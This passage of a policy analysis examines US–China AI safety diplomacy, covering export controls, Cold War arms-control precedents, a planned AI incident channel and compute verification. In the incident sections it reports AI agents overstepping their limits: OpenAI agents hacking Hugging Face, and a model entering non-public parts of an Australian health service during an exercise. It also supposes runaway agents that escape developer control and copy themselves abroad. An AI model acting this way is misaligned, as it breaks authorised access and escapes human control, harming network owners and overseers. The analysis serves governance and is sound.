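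Weak orders therefore count against the idea that the United States can secure Chinese restraint by offering H200s. But until November, Chinese companies could rent better American chips abroad without importing anything, so weak orders don't show that China is indifferent to American chips. Existing data centres have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. If H200 orders rise once the rented chips are gone, China's need for chips will have outweighed its fear of depending on the United States, and American leverage will look stronger. If orders stay low, Beijing will have shown that it prefers slower progress to that dependence.

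US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that export controls had not been on the agenda when the two delegations discussed AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. If the controls were leverage for safety, American negotiators would have used them in these talks. So far they have used them to obtain minerals instead. But if the controls had removed China's incentive to take part, it would not have agreed to talks that left out its main grievance.

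Keeping export controls out of AI safety talks makes modest agreements easier, because a dispute over chips need not delay a hotline for reporting AI accidents. It also limits what the talks can achieve, since China would probably want computing power in return for accepting limits on training. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the negotiations on both trade and AI, so they could combine the two whenever their presidents wished.

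## Earlier agreements between rivals who denied each other technology

American and Soviet negotiators also kept export controls out of their arms talks. The two countries agreed to limit their most dangerous weapons while the United States and its allies embargoed strategic technology. So one government can deny another technology and still cooperate with it on safety. Other attempts were less successful, for reasons that are relevant to AI.

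### The CoCom embargo and superpower arms control

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, describes an informal group with no founding treaty and no power to punish its members. They agreed unanimously on what to withhold from communist countries. Their three lists covered munitions, atomic energy, and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members argued longest over the third list. CoCom eventually had 17 members and closed in 1994, according to The Insider.

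During those years the superpowers signed a series of arms agreements. In May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. SALT II followed in 1979. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of land-based missiles, and the START treaty of 1991 cut long-range weapons.

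The embargo list hardly changed while the first agreements took shape. It went from 156 items in September 1969, two months before SALT began, to 151 in September 1972 and 149 in 1976. But détente softened the embargo through exceptions. Members could ask CoCom to approve individual sales, and the value of approved exceptions rose from $19 million in 1969 to $214 million in 1977, when computers made up 63 per cent of the total. Members refused only 31 of 1,087 requests in 1977, and the United States objected in 30 of the 31.

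The SALT II talks continued despite an open quarrel over technology. In July 1978 President Carter refused to license an American computer for the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision in April 1979, two months before he signed the treaty, but the contract eventually went to a French company. Earlier, in June 1973, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had signed an agreement to cooperate on peaceful atomic energy, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, although CoCom still controlled nuclear goods.

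Rough parity helped make this possible. The preamble of *SALT II* (1979) refers to a "principle of equality and equal security". By the 1970s each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, and a few dozen hidden missiles would not have changed that. In the trust threshold, S (the payoff from being cheated) was therefore close to P (the payoff when neither side cooperates), so neither government needed much trust to accept a limit.

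The embargo also had little effect on the weapons under negotiation, because the Soviet Union designed and built its own missiles. The two blocs traded little in any case. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* traces this to Stalin, who kept his allies out of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe. Soviet leaders never relied on Western technology the way Chinese AI companies have relied on Nvidia's chips.

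The negotiators also chose limits that each side could check from a distance. Researchers had worked intensively on ways to verify an agreement without entering the other country, according to a State Department account, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The 1972 agreements relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Both governments promised not to interfere with them or hide weapons from them, and set up a joint commission to discuss complaints. Satellites could count missile silos but could not see how many warheads each missile carried, so the interim agreement limited launchers.

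In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments formally observed its main limits until 1986, according to *SALT Treaties*. Neither government let the other's officials examine its missile bases or watch the gates of a missile factory until the INF Treaty, fifteen years after the first SALT agreements.

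### Article X and the Australia Group

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Its members promise in Article III not to help anyone acquire such weapons, and in Article X to exchange biological equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible for peaceful purposes. These promises can conflict over equipment with both uses, such as a tank that can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. An exporter can cite Article III when refusing to sell the tank, and the buyer can cite Article X when objecting to the refusal.

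The Australia Group is a club of governments that coordinate their refusals to export materials for chemical and biological weapons. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) reports that governments formed it in 1985, after a UN investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war revealed that some of the materials had come from Western countries, and extended it to biology in 1991. Each member issues its own export licences, but all use common lists and follow a policy of not undercutting one another's refusals. Neither Russia nor China belongs to the group.

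In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits to laboratories. Western governments mainly wanted ways to check compliance, but they could get consensus on the talks only by also putting Article X on the agenda. Some developing countries then tried to use the protocol to prohibit supplier groups. They failed, but the attempt added to American worries about export controls, according to the Arms Control Association.

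On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected both the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and any amended version of it. He said in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the convention was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty". He was perplexed that some delegations wanted trade benefits in return for security measures, since he thought their countries were the most likely to face a biological threat.

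On the same day, Cuba replied that American "hegemonic" interests were holding the world hostage, the analyst Jenni Rissanen reported in *United States Rejects Protocol* (2001). Her next bulletin, *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (2001), recorded more detailed objections. Iran complained that Washington gave informal supplier clubs the same status as treaties that all countries had negotiated. Brazil wanted a balance between verification and cooperation and refused to accept treaties based "solely on verification". China joined a mild statement by the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, but made no public comment of its own.

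The trade dispute made the talks more hostile, but it probably did not decide their outcome. Mahley spent longer arguing that inspections could not work. A limited number of recognisable plants make the main ingredients for chemical weapons, he said, but the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant biological facilities. He expected inspectors to visit a nearly random sample of a nearly random list, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat, and warned that they might expose commercial secrets and American defences against germ weapons.

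Australia, which chairs the supplier group, disagreed with him. Its delegation thought the draft protected secrets well enough and would make cheating harder. A government could evidently support both export controls and the protocol. Some fifty countries, nearly all the participants, had endorsed the compromise text as a basis for finishing the talks. But Rissanen reported a suspicion that a few had done so only because they expected the United States to reject it.

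The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) still lists Article X cooperation beside compliance and verification. In June 2026 the Australia Group (2026) encouraged progress on these issues and repeated the suppliers' usual answer, that export controls make sensitive trade possible by creating confidence. China has argued the opposite at the UN General Assembly, which adopted China's resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Every member of the Australia Group voted against them or abstained. Brockmann attributes support for the resolutions partly to developing countries' old grievances about sanctions and refused licences.

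Export controls have met less resistance when they came from a body in which more countries have a voice. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to control materials for weapons of mass destruction. Many countries outside the Australia Group, a club of supplier states, then adopted versions of its control lists, including some that might have resented the same rules if they had come from the group itself.

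### Article IV and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In Article IV, members affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. In 1974 India, which had not joined, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for selling nuclear goods.

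Non-aligned governments have complained for decades that the group restricts what Article IV promised them, and Iran has cited the article in defence of its uranium enrichment. Suppliers reply that Article IV makes the right conditional on the duty not to build weapons. They weakened their position in 2008 when, at American urging, they exempted India from their main condition for nuclear trade even though it had not joined the treaty. Critics can also quote Christopher Ford, who as a US assistant secretary of state said in *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* (2019) that officials in his field usually think "more in terms of denying opportunities than of creating them".

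Yet the treaty has lasted. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Iraq and Iran ran secret programmes, but the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check compliance, has become better at finding undeclared work. Most members also benefit when their neighbours don't have nuclear weapons, whatever they think of the suppliers. The resentment still leads many non-aligned governments to insist that the stricter inspections introduced in 1997 remain voluntary.

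### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s and shared information about them with the Soviet Union, because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. At the time, CoCom, the Western export-control committee, restricted the sale of many ordinary machines to the Soviet bloc.

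Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines why the United States helped some nuclear states secure their weapons and refused others. Ding attributes the difference to the complexity of the technology and to relations between technical experts. An official can explain the basic idea of a weapon lock in a lecture, but sharing a sophisticated device requires engineers to work together, and each side must trust the other not to use the contact to learn weapon secrets.

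RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes that earlier contact between experts helped the exchange with Moscow, while a lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise favoured sharing. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to nuclear cooperation and was eager to learn. But regular exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories began only in the mid-1990s and collapsed within a few years amid American accusations of spying.

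American officials also worried that if the locks gave Pakistan's leaders more control over their weapons, the leaders might keep them ready to fire, which could increase the overall danger. The same objection applies to AI, since some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful to a rival's army.

Hostility alone cannot explain these choices, because the Soviet Union was a far more dangerous opponent than Pakistan. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, including Ding, cite Cold War nuclear safety in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) as evidence that rivals can cooperate even on matters tied to their competition. The precedent is encouraging for narrow technical help but weak support for limits on AI training, because the United States gave up very little by describing a lock and did not need to check whether Soviet engineers installed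 one.

### The Iran deal and the 2015 cyber accord

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to keep its enriched uranium far below weapons grade and to admit inspectors, in return for relief from sanctions. The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Trump still withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, objecting that some of the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year, then exceeded them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, although the deal allowed only 3.67 per cent.

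Verification worked under the Iran nuclear deal, but the agreement still failed when the United States left without having found a violation. Beijing has particular reason to weigh this precedent because President Trump, who made that decision, is now offering it commitments. However, Trump had campaigned against his predecessor's deal and might be slower to abandon one of his own, at least until his term ends in January 2029. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, whereas Iran had little ability to hurt the American economy. Ratification would offer only limited protection, since President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 even though the Senate had approved it.

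The other 2015 agreement was between the United States and China. That September, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The promise did not cover spying for national security. Relations over technology were already poor. In 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies. In early 2015 it cut off four Chinese supercomputing centres from advanced Intel chips, and shortly before the summit its officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions.

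Hacking declined for a while. In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that the intrusions it attributed to groups in China had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the fall began in mid-2014, a year before the promise, so criminal charges, public exposure and the reorganisation of the Chinese military may explain much of it. The groups may also have become harder to detect. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to hack American technology and drug companies within weeks of the summit. By late 2018 US officials said openly that China had broken the agreement, which China denied.

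The accord was hard to verify because it banned copying only for certain purposes. An investigator might show that a Chinese group copied an aircraft design, but the accord forbade this only if the aim was to help a company rather than the air force. A ban on distillation would have a similar weakness if it depended on why a laboratory had collected another model's answers. However, the threat of sanctions did not prevent the 2015 promise and probably helped bring it about.

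### Comparing the cases

| Case | Parity | Observability | Did controls come first? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet arms treaties | Rough parity | High for launchers | Yes | Both sides mostly complied; the US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019 |
| Biological weapons protocol | US well ahead in biotechnology | Low | Before the protocol talks, but after Article X | Failed in 2001 |
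| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Unequal by design | Fairly high, with gaps | No, the treaty came first | Survives, with one withdrawal |
| Nuclear locks, Soviet Union | US ahead | Hardly needed | Yes | US shared information |
| Nuclear locks, China and Pakistan | US far ahead | Low | Yes | US withheld the technology |
| Iran nuclear deal | Very unequal | High | Yes | Iran complied, then the US withdrew |
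| 2015 cyber accord | US had more secrets to lose | Partial | Yes | Hacking fell, then US officials alleged violations |

Seven well-known cases are too few to establish a general rule, and each outcome had other causes. In these cases, the existence of export controls does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Whether the parties could observe compliance distinguishes them better, though the Iran case shows that being able to observe compliance cannot keep a government in a deal.

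The SALT agreements did not promise trade, so the embargo broke none of their terms. In the biological and nuclear treaties, however, governments promised the fullest possible exchange of technology, and suppliers later organised to restrict it. Countries that were refused technology saw each refusal as a broken promise.

On access to technology, the AI case resembles SALT more than the Biological Weapons Convention. American chip controls began in 2022, before the two governments held any official AI talks, and no safety agreement entitles China to chips. But Xi's call for open access to AI closely resembles the convention's Article X. If diplomats put a general promise of access into a safety agreement to win Chinese consent, Beijing could treat every later chip rule as a violation. They would do better to specify the exact chips and conditions, or to leave access out.

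SALT is a less encouraging precedent in other ways. CoCom withheld computers from the Soviet bloc, while the treaties limited missiles. In AI, the most obvious thing for an agreement to count is chips, which Washington is withholding from China. Soviet leaders could accept limits because their arsenal already matched the American one, whereas China would be accepting them while behind and might fear that the limits would keep it behind.

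In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting only countries with internationally certified AI regulation import the most advanced chips, much as the NPT linked nuclear trade to inspections. Export controls would then give countries a reason to seek certification. The rule would be easier to enforce than nuclear trade controls because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the incentive would have little effect on China if it prefers its own chips, as its few orders for the H200 suggest it may.

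Civilian companies hold AI technology, whereas the superpowers owned the missiles they agreed to limit. But Belfield counts only five to ten large companies at the frontier, which would be easier to supervise than the tens of thousands of biological facilities Mahley cites. That advantage depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute.

Software is far easier to copy than a missile. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors could watch Soviet crews destroy a missile and know that it was gone. A company that deletes a dangerous model may still have a copy, and so may anyone who has stolen one. A limit on possessing certain models would therefore be as hard to check as the ban on germ weapons. The closest equivalent to a missile silo is a large data centre, which satellites can see, but satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to train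 a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

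## Incident alerts, testing exchanges and shared safety research

Some commitments on AI don't need inspectors, because a government that keeps them loses little if the other side doesn't. Most of what the United States and China have agreed about AI since 2024 is of this kind.

| Step | Promise | Form | Could the other government see compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | None beyond an exchange of views | Separate statements | Attendance only |
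| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching passages in separate statements | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Government talks on AI | Official announcement | Yes, the talks began in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Two separate lists of outcomes | Meetings yes, unsent warnings no |
| Bessent's speech, November 2026 | An exchange of testing practices | One official's expectation | The exchange yes, the use of the practices no |
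| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action | Spoken, according to Bessent | No |

In Geneva, American and Chinese officials spent a day explaining how their countries saw the risks of AI. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can inspect the other's launch systems, but the agreement required little of the United States, which had already adopted the rule in 2022.

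Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under Trump. He Lifeng and Bessent held the meeting during trade consultations between 20 and 23 September, and the two governments agreed to meet again before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

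The second meeting should be the easiest of these promises to check. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that both governments had confirmed the meeting for 27 November, but in early December it was still unclear whether it had taken place. A delay of a few weeks would mean little, but if one government failed to turn up, the other would have reason to doubt that it would answer an urgent message.

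### The two texts of September 2026

The American and Chinese governments published separate lists of what their presidents had agreed in Washington. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its points. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

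The US and Chinese passages on AI are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said the presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese ministry wrote of an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" and did not mention an agreement on the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the ministry later said it "respects the US side's wording", without confirming or denying Trump's account.

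A government that wanted to hide an accident could use the difference as an excuse, arguing that an ordinary hacking agent was not a superintelligence. But Bessent uses "SI" for military software in general, which suggests that the Americans have only renamed AI. A one-sentence definition of "SI" would remove the ambiguity.

The governments differ more seriously over what the dialogue is for. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an important pathway for global AI and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). The two governments can exchange warnings without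 resolving this disagreement, but it would become an obstacle if Beijing wanted to turn the results of the talks into rules for other countries.

### Two promises that rest on Bessent's word

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the dialogue did not include this exchange. Each government would know whether the other had sent useful documents, but not whether any laboratory used them.

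Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposed that the talks next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a much larger step. The American review scheme is voluntary, so Bessent could describe good testing to his Chinese counterparts but could not promise that every American company would do it.

The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is an even weaker commitment. VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement after the meeting. Bessent also described it in two ways in a single sentence quoted by AsiaOne, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

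The US government also has not explained how much human involvement is enough. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions. He agreed that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer might then approve every attack without really deciding on any. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

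### How an incident channel would work

The governments have disclosed little about the incident channel beyond its existence. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to report. A working channel needs answers on five points.

An alert system needs to define which events oblige a government to send a warning. Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. The Chinese text, which the business outlet Yicai carried, uses *shijian*, a broad word for an event or incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. Officials would receive too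 many minor reports if the threshold were low, but a high threshold would delay warnings about serious incidents until someone had proved how serious the incidents were.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident offers a model for AI incident alerts. It requires countries to give warning when a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. An AI version could cover any system that has escaped its developer's control and has reached, or may reach, networks in the other country.

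Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but a developer will usually discover a runaway agent before any minister does. The company then has to warn its own government, which has to reach an official in the other capital who is on duty and has authority to act. Neither government has announced who will staff the line.

The message could be short. A notice under the nuclear convention should give the time, place and nature of the accident, its likely course and the protective measures taken. An AI warning could identify the networks the system had entered, the accounts and internet addresses it was using, and whether it could copy itself. The recipient would not need the model's weights or a description of how it was built.

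Authentication has two parts, and the easier one is confirming that a message came from the other government. Washington and Moscow solved this in 1963 with teleprinters and one-time keys, which are random sequences used only once. They exchanged the keys through their embassies, so neither had to show the other its secret cipher machines. Written messages also have an advantage over telephone calls now that AI can imitate a voice.

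The harder part is knowing whether the message is true. A government could hack its rival deliberately, then claim that a runaway agent did it. A warning would be more believable if it included information that an attacker would want to keep secret, such as every account and address the agents had used, so that the victim could block them at once. An attacker might disclose only some of its access, but it would still lose that part.

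Finally, the recipient has to reply. It should at least confirm that it has the message, check its networks and ask questions before retaliating. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche noted that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

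Earlier channels between the US and China give some reason for concern. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but made little use of it afterward, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

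### Why a government would warn its rival, or stay silent

Suppose agents from an American laboratory have accidentally broken into a Chinese network. If Washington says nothing, China discovers the intrusion with probability d, and then mistakes it for a deliberate attack with probability m. If Washington sends a warning, China certainly knows about the intrusion but mistakes it for an attack with a lower probability, w. L is the harm that Chinese retaliation would do to the United States. c is the cost of the warning itself, including embarrassment and anything it reveals about American models. A warning is worthwhile when

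(d × m − w) × L > c

Suppose L is 100 and c is 10. If d is 0.8, m is 0.3 and w is 0.05, the left side is 19 and Washington should send the warning. If the probability that China discovers the intrusion is only 0.4, the left side falls to 7 and Washington should stay silent. It should also stay silent if China is good at detection but distrusts American messages. With d at 0.8 and w at 0.2, for example, the left side is 4.

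The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government is more likely to disclose an accident when it expects others to discover it anyway and to believe its account. The Soviet government's behaviour after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 fits the part about discovery. It made no public announcement for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Countries adopted the notification convention five months later.

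The formula leaves out the help a recipient could give, which is another reason to warn early. If the agents are copying themselves onto Chinese servers, only Chinese engineers can switch those servers off. Fear of lawsuits or investors may discourage the company from warning early, especially while it is still unsure what happened. A government would be most reluctant to report an accident in a secret military programme, even though a rival could easily mistake such an accident for an attack.

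### The Hugging Face attack and the cryptographic weaknesses

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two months before the governments agreed on the channel. Under the American proposal, officials might well have decided that an attack on a private company was not a national security threat and sent no alert. But Chinese developers publish many of their open-weight models on Hugging Face, so they had good reason to ask whether the agents had altered any files.

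A useful warning to Beijing would have covered when the attack took place, which files the agents had reached and whether OpenAI had stopped them. Chinese developers could then have compared the files on the platform with their own copies, allowing Beijing to confirm part of the warning without trusting Washington. Confirming the rest would have depended on OpenAI, since only the company had full records of its agents' activity. Harjani's complaint that the planned system does not involve the private sector is therefore serious.

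The case would have been harder if the agents had entered a government network. EconoTimes reports that in June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally and could accept OpenAI's explanation fairly easily. A Chinese ministry that discovered a similar intrusion might suspect American intelligence, and a warning that came afterwards would look like an excuse.

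On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that tests of unreleased models had exposed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and US officials briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). There is no public indication that anyone warned Beijing.

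Even a cooperative American government would withhold the technical details, because they could help Chinese intelligence read other countries' messages, so its silence in this case would not prove bad faith. A general warning to adopt newer encryption standards sooner would be much safer to share, and the public statement already gave China that warning. An incident channel is better suited to accidents that both governments want to end than to discoveries that one could use against the other.

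### Which safety knowledge rivals can share

Exchanging research raises the same difficulty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) asks whether joint work in a given area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable. Both governments have to understand a verification method before they can rely on it, so sharing its details makes it more useful. A protocol for reporting accidents describes what officials should do and need not reveal how anyone's model works.

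Applying their three risks to the subjects that Washington and Beijing might discuss gives roughly this picture:

| Knowledge | Benefit for safety | Risk of sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions and contact procedures | Faster, calmer responses | Very low |
| General methods of designing tests | Better testing in both countries | Low, since many are already public |
| Ways to verify an agreement | Makes stricter agreements possible | Low on paper, higher once inspectors see real hardware |
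| Test results for a named model | Show its specific weaknesses | Reveal a developer's progress and how to attack the model |
| Questions that probe knowledge of weapons | Help to identify dangerous models | Could guide a weapons programme |
| Methods that make models follow instructions | Fewer accidents | Possibly high, because armies want obedient models too |

RAND's study of AI security talks with China expresses the last concern by comparing safety research to brakes, since a driver with better brakes can go faster. For example, safety researchers helped develop training with human feedback to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots far more useful and profitable.

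The comparison with brakes also supports sharing, because a fast car without them endangers everyone on the road. How much a rival gains depends on what it already has. Official talks about a published method give Chinese laboratories little they could not read for themselves, but talks about an unpublished one might save them months of work. Negotiators therefore have to judge each method separately, because they can learn little about what a rival would gain from the fact that a method is described as "safety" research.

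Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries. They examined the documents in the original languages and classified the risks and forms of governance that each discussed. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency, system reliability and the need to consult many groups.

This is a sensible way to choose a first agenda, but it measures only what officials and companies write. Colville's work on Chinese standards shows that similar words can refer to quite different tests. The overlaps are also more useful for talks about ordinary reliability than about runaway agents or weapons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. For testing, each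 country could run a shared method on its own models and at first discuss only problems with the method.

Unofficial meetings have helped prepare for this kind of cooperation. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University began discussing AI and security in 2019, five years before Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. In March 2024, a group of prominent Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that none should help design weapons of mass destruction.

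Participants in such meetings can try out ideas that their governments could later disown, and they get to know the people they might need to call in an emergency. In the nuclear cases, earlier contact between experts made technical help easier. But scientists cannot commit their governments or the companies that build the models, and neither government has adopted the red lines as binding limits.

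### Keeping safety talks apart from trade and chips

The AI dialogue is formally part of the two countries' trade consultations, whereas diplomats and technology officials led the 2024 talks in Geneva. After the Beijing summit, researchers at Fudan University attributed the change to the trade teams' frequent and stable contact. They also expected the new arrangement to shift the dialogue towards export controls. That had not happened by September, when Greer said the controls were not on the AI agenda.

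AI talks held separately from trade negotiations would be less exposed to disputes over tariffs and chips. But the separate talks that began in Geneva lasted only one round, and the trade teams later restarted them. A change of president may explain this better than which ministry led the talks. Still, Bessent and He Lifeng can reach their presidents quickly, which a new technical committee might struggle to do.

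Separating an AI channel from trade disputes on paper would also give it limited protection. The hotline that Beijing suspended in 2022 had nothing to do with trade. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing has used safety channels to show its anger over unrelated matters, and it could do the same with a channel for AI.

A better arrangement would leave the broader dialogue with the trade teams and give the incident line its own permanent technical staff. The governments could promise in writing to keep the line open during disputes, including those over Taiwan. They could also send test messages every day. Washington and Moscow tested their line every hour. Regular tests would let each government check part of the promise, because an unanswered message would reveal a problem before an emergency. The military working group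 on crisis communication, which first met on 2 and 3 November, could handle accidents involving weapons in a similar way.

Information is harder to separate than staff. If a Chinese developer reported that its model had escaped by finding new flaws in software, American officials would learn how capable the model was and might then tighten chip controls. Beijing could ask Washington to promise not to use incident reports to justify new restrictions, but it could not see what had influenced Washington's decisions. It would therefore have a reason to keep its reports vague, and reports about the most capable models would probably be the vaguest.

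## Counting AI chips and checking what they compute

A vague incident report may do little harm, but a government that believes a rival's false declaration about AI training could lose its lead or its chance of catching up. The evidence needed to expose a false declaration depends on what the agreement limits.

A cap on the size of training runs limits how much computation each run can use. Inspectors who know how many chips a country has, and how long those chips spent on each job, can check the cap without learning how the resulting models behave. To check a ban on releasing unsafe models, however, inspectors need evidence that a particular model passed the agreed tests and that the company is running that same model for its users.

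A halt to all frontier development is harder to check than either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval for those above 10^22. It would also restrict some research, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same chips. Monitoring power use would not reveal a researcher's new idea, so the proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with the research restrictions.

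Narrow claims need less evidence than broad ones, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. A government can prove that it tested a particular model without accounting for every data centre in the country, but it has to account for nearly all its AI chips to prove that it trained no other large model.

That accounting requires finding the chips and learning what the declared ones do. A government planning to cheat will do so where inspectors are less likely to catch it, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the lower of the two chances. Suppose inspectors would catch forbidden work at a declared site 95 per cent of the time but would find a hidden site only half the time. With the payoffs used earlier and both governments subject to checks, the follower's trust threshold would be 0.67, compared with 0.40 when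 the chance of timely detection was 80 per cent. Better monitoring of declared sites would not lower the threshold.

### How many hidden chips would matter

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10^26 operations. That is ten times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 per cent of the maximum for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, each one performs

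989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

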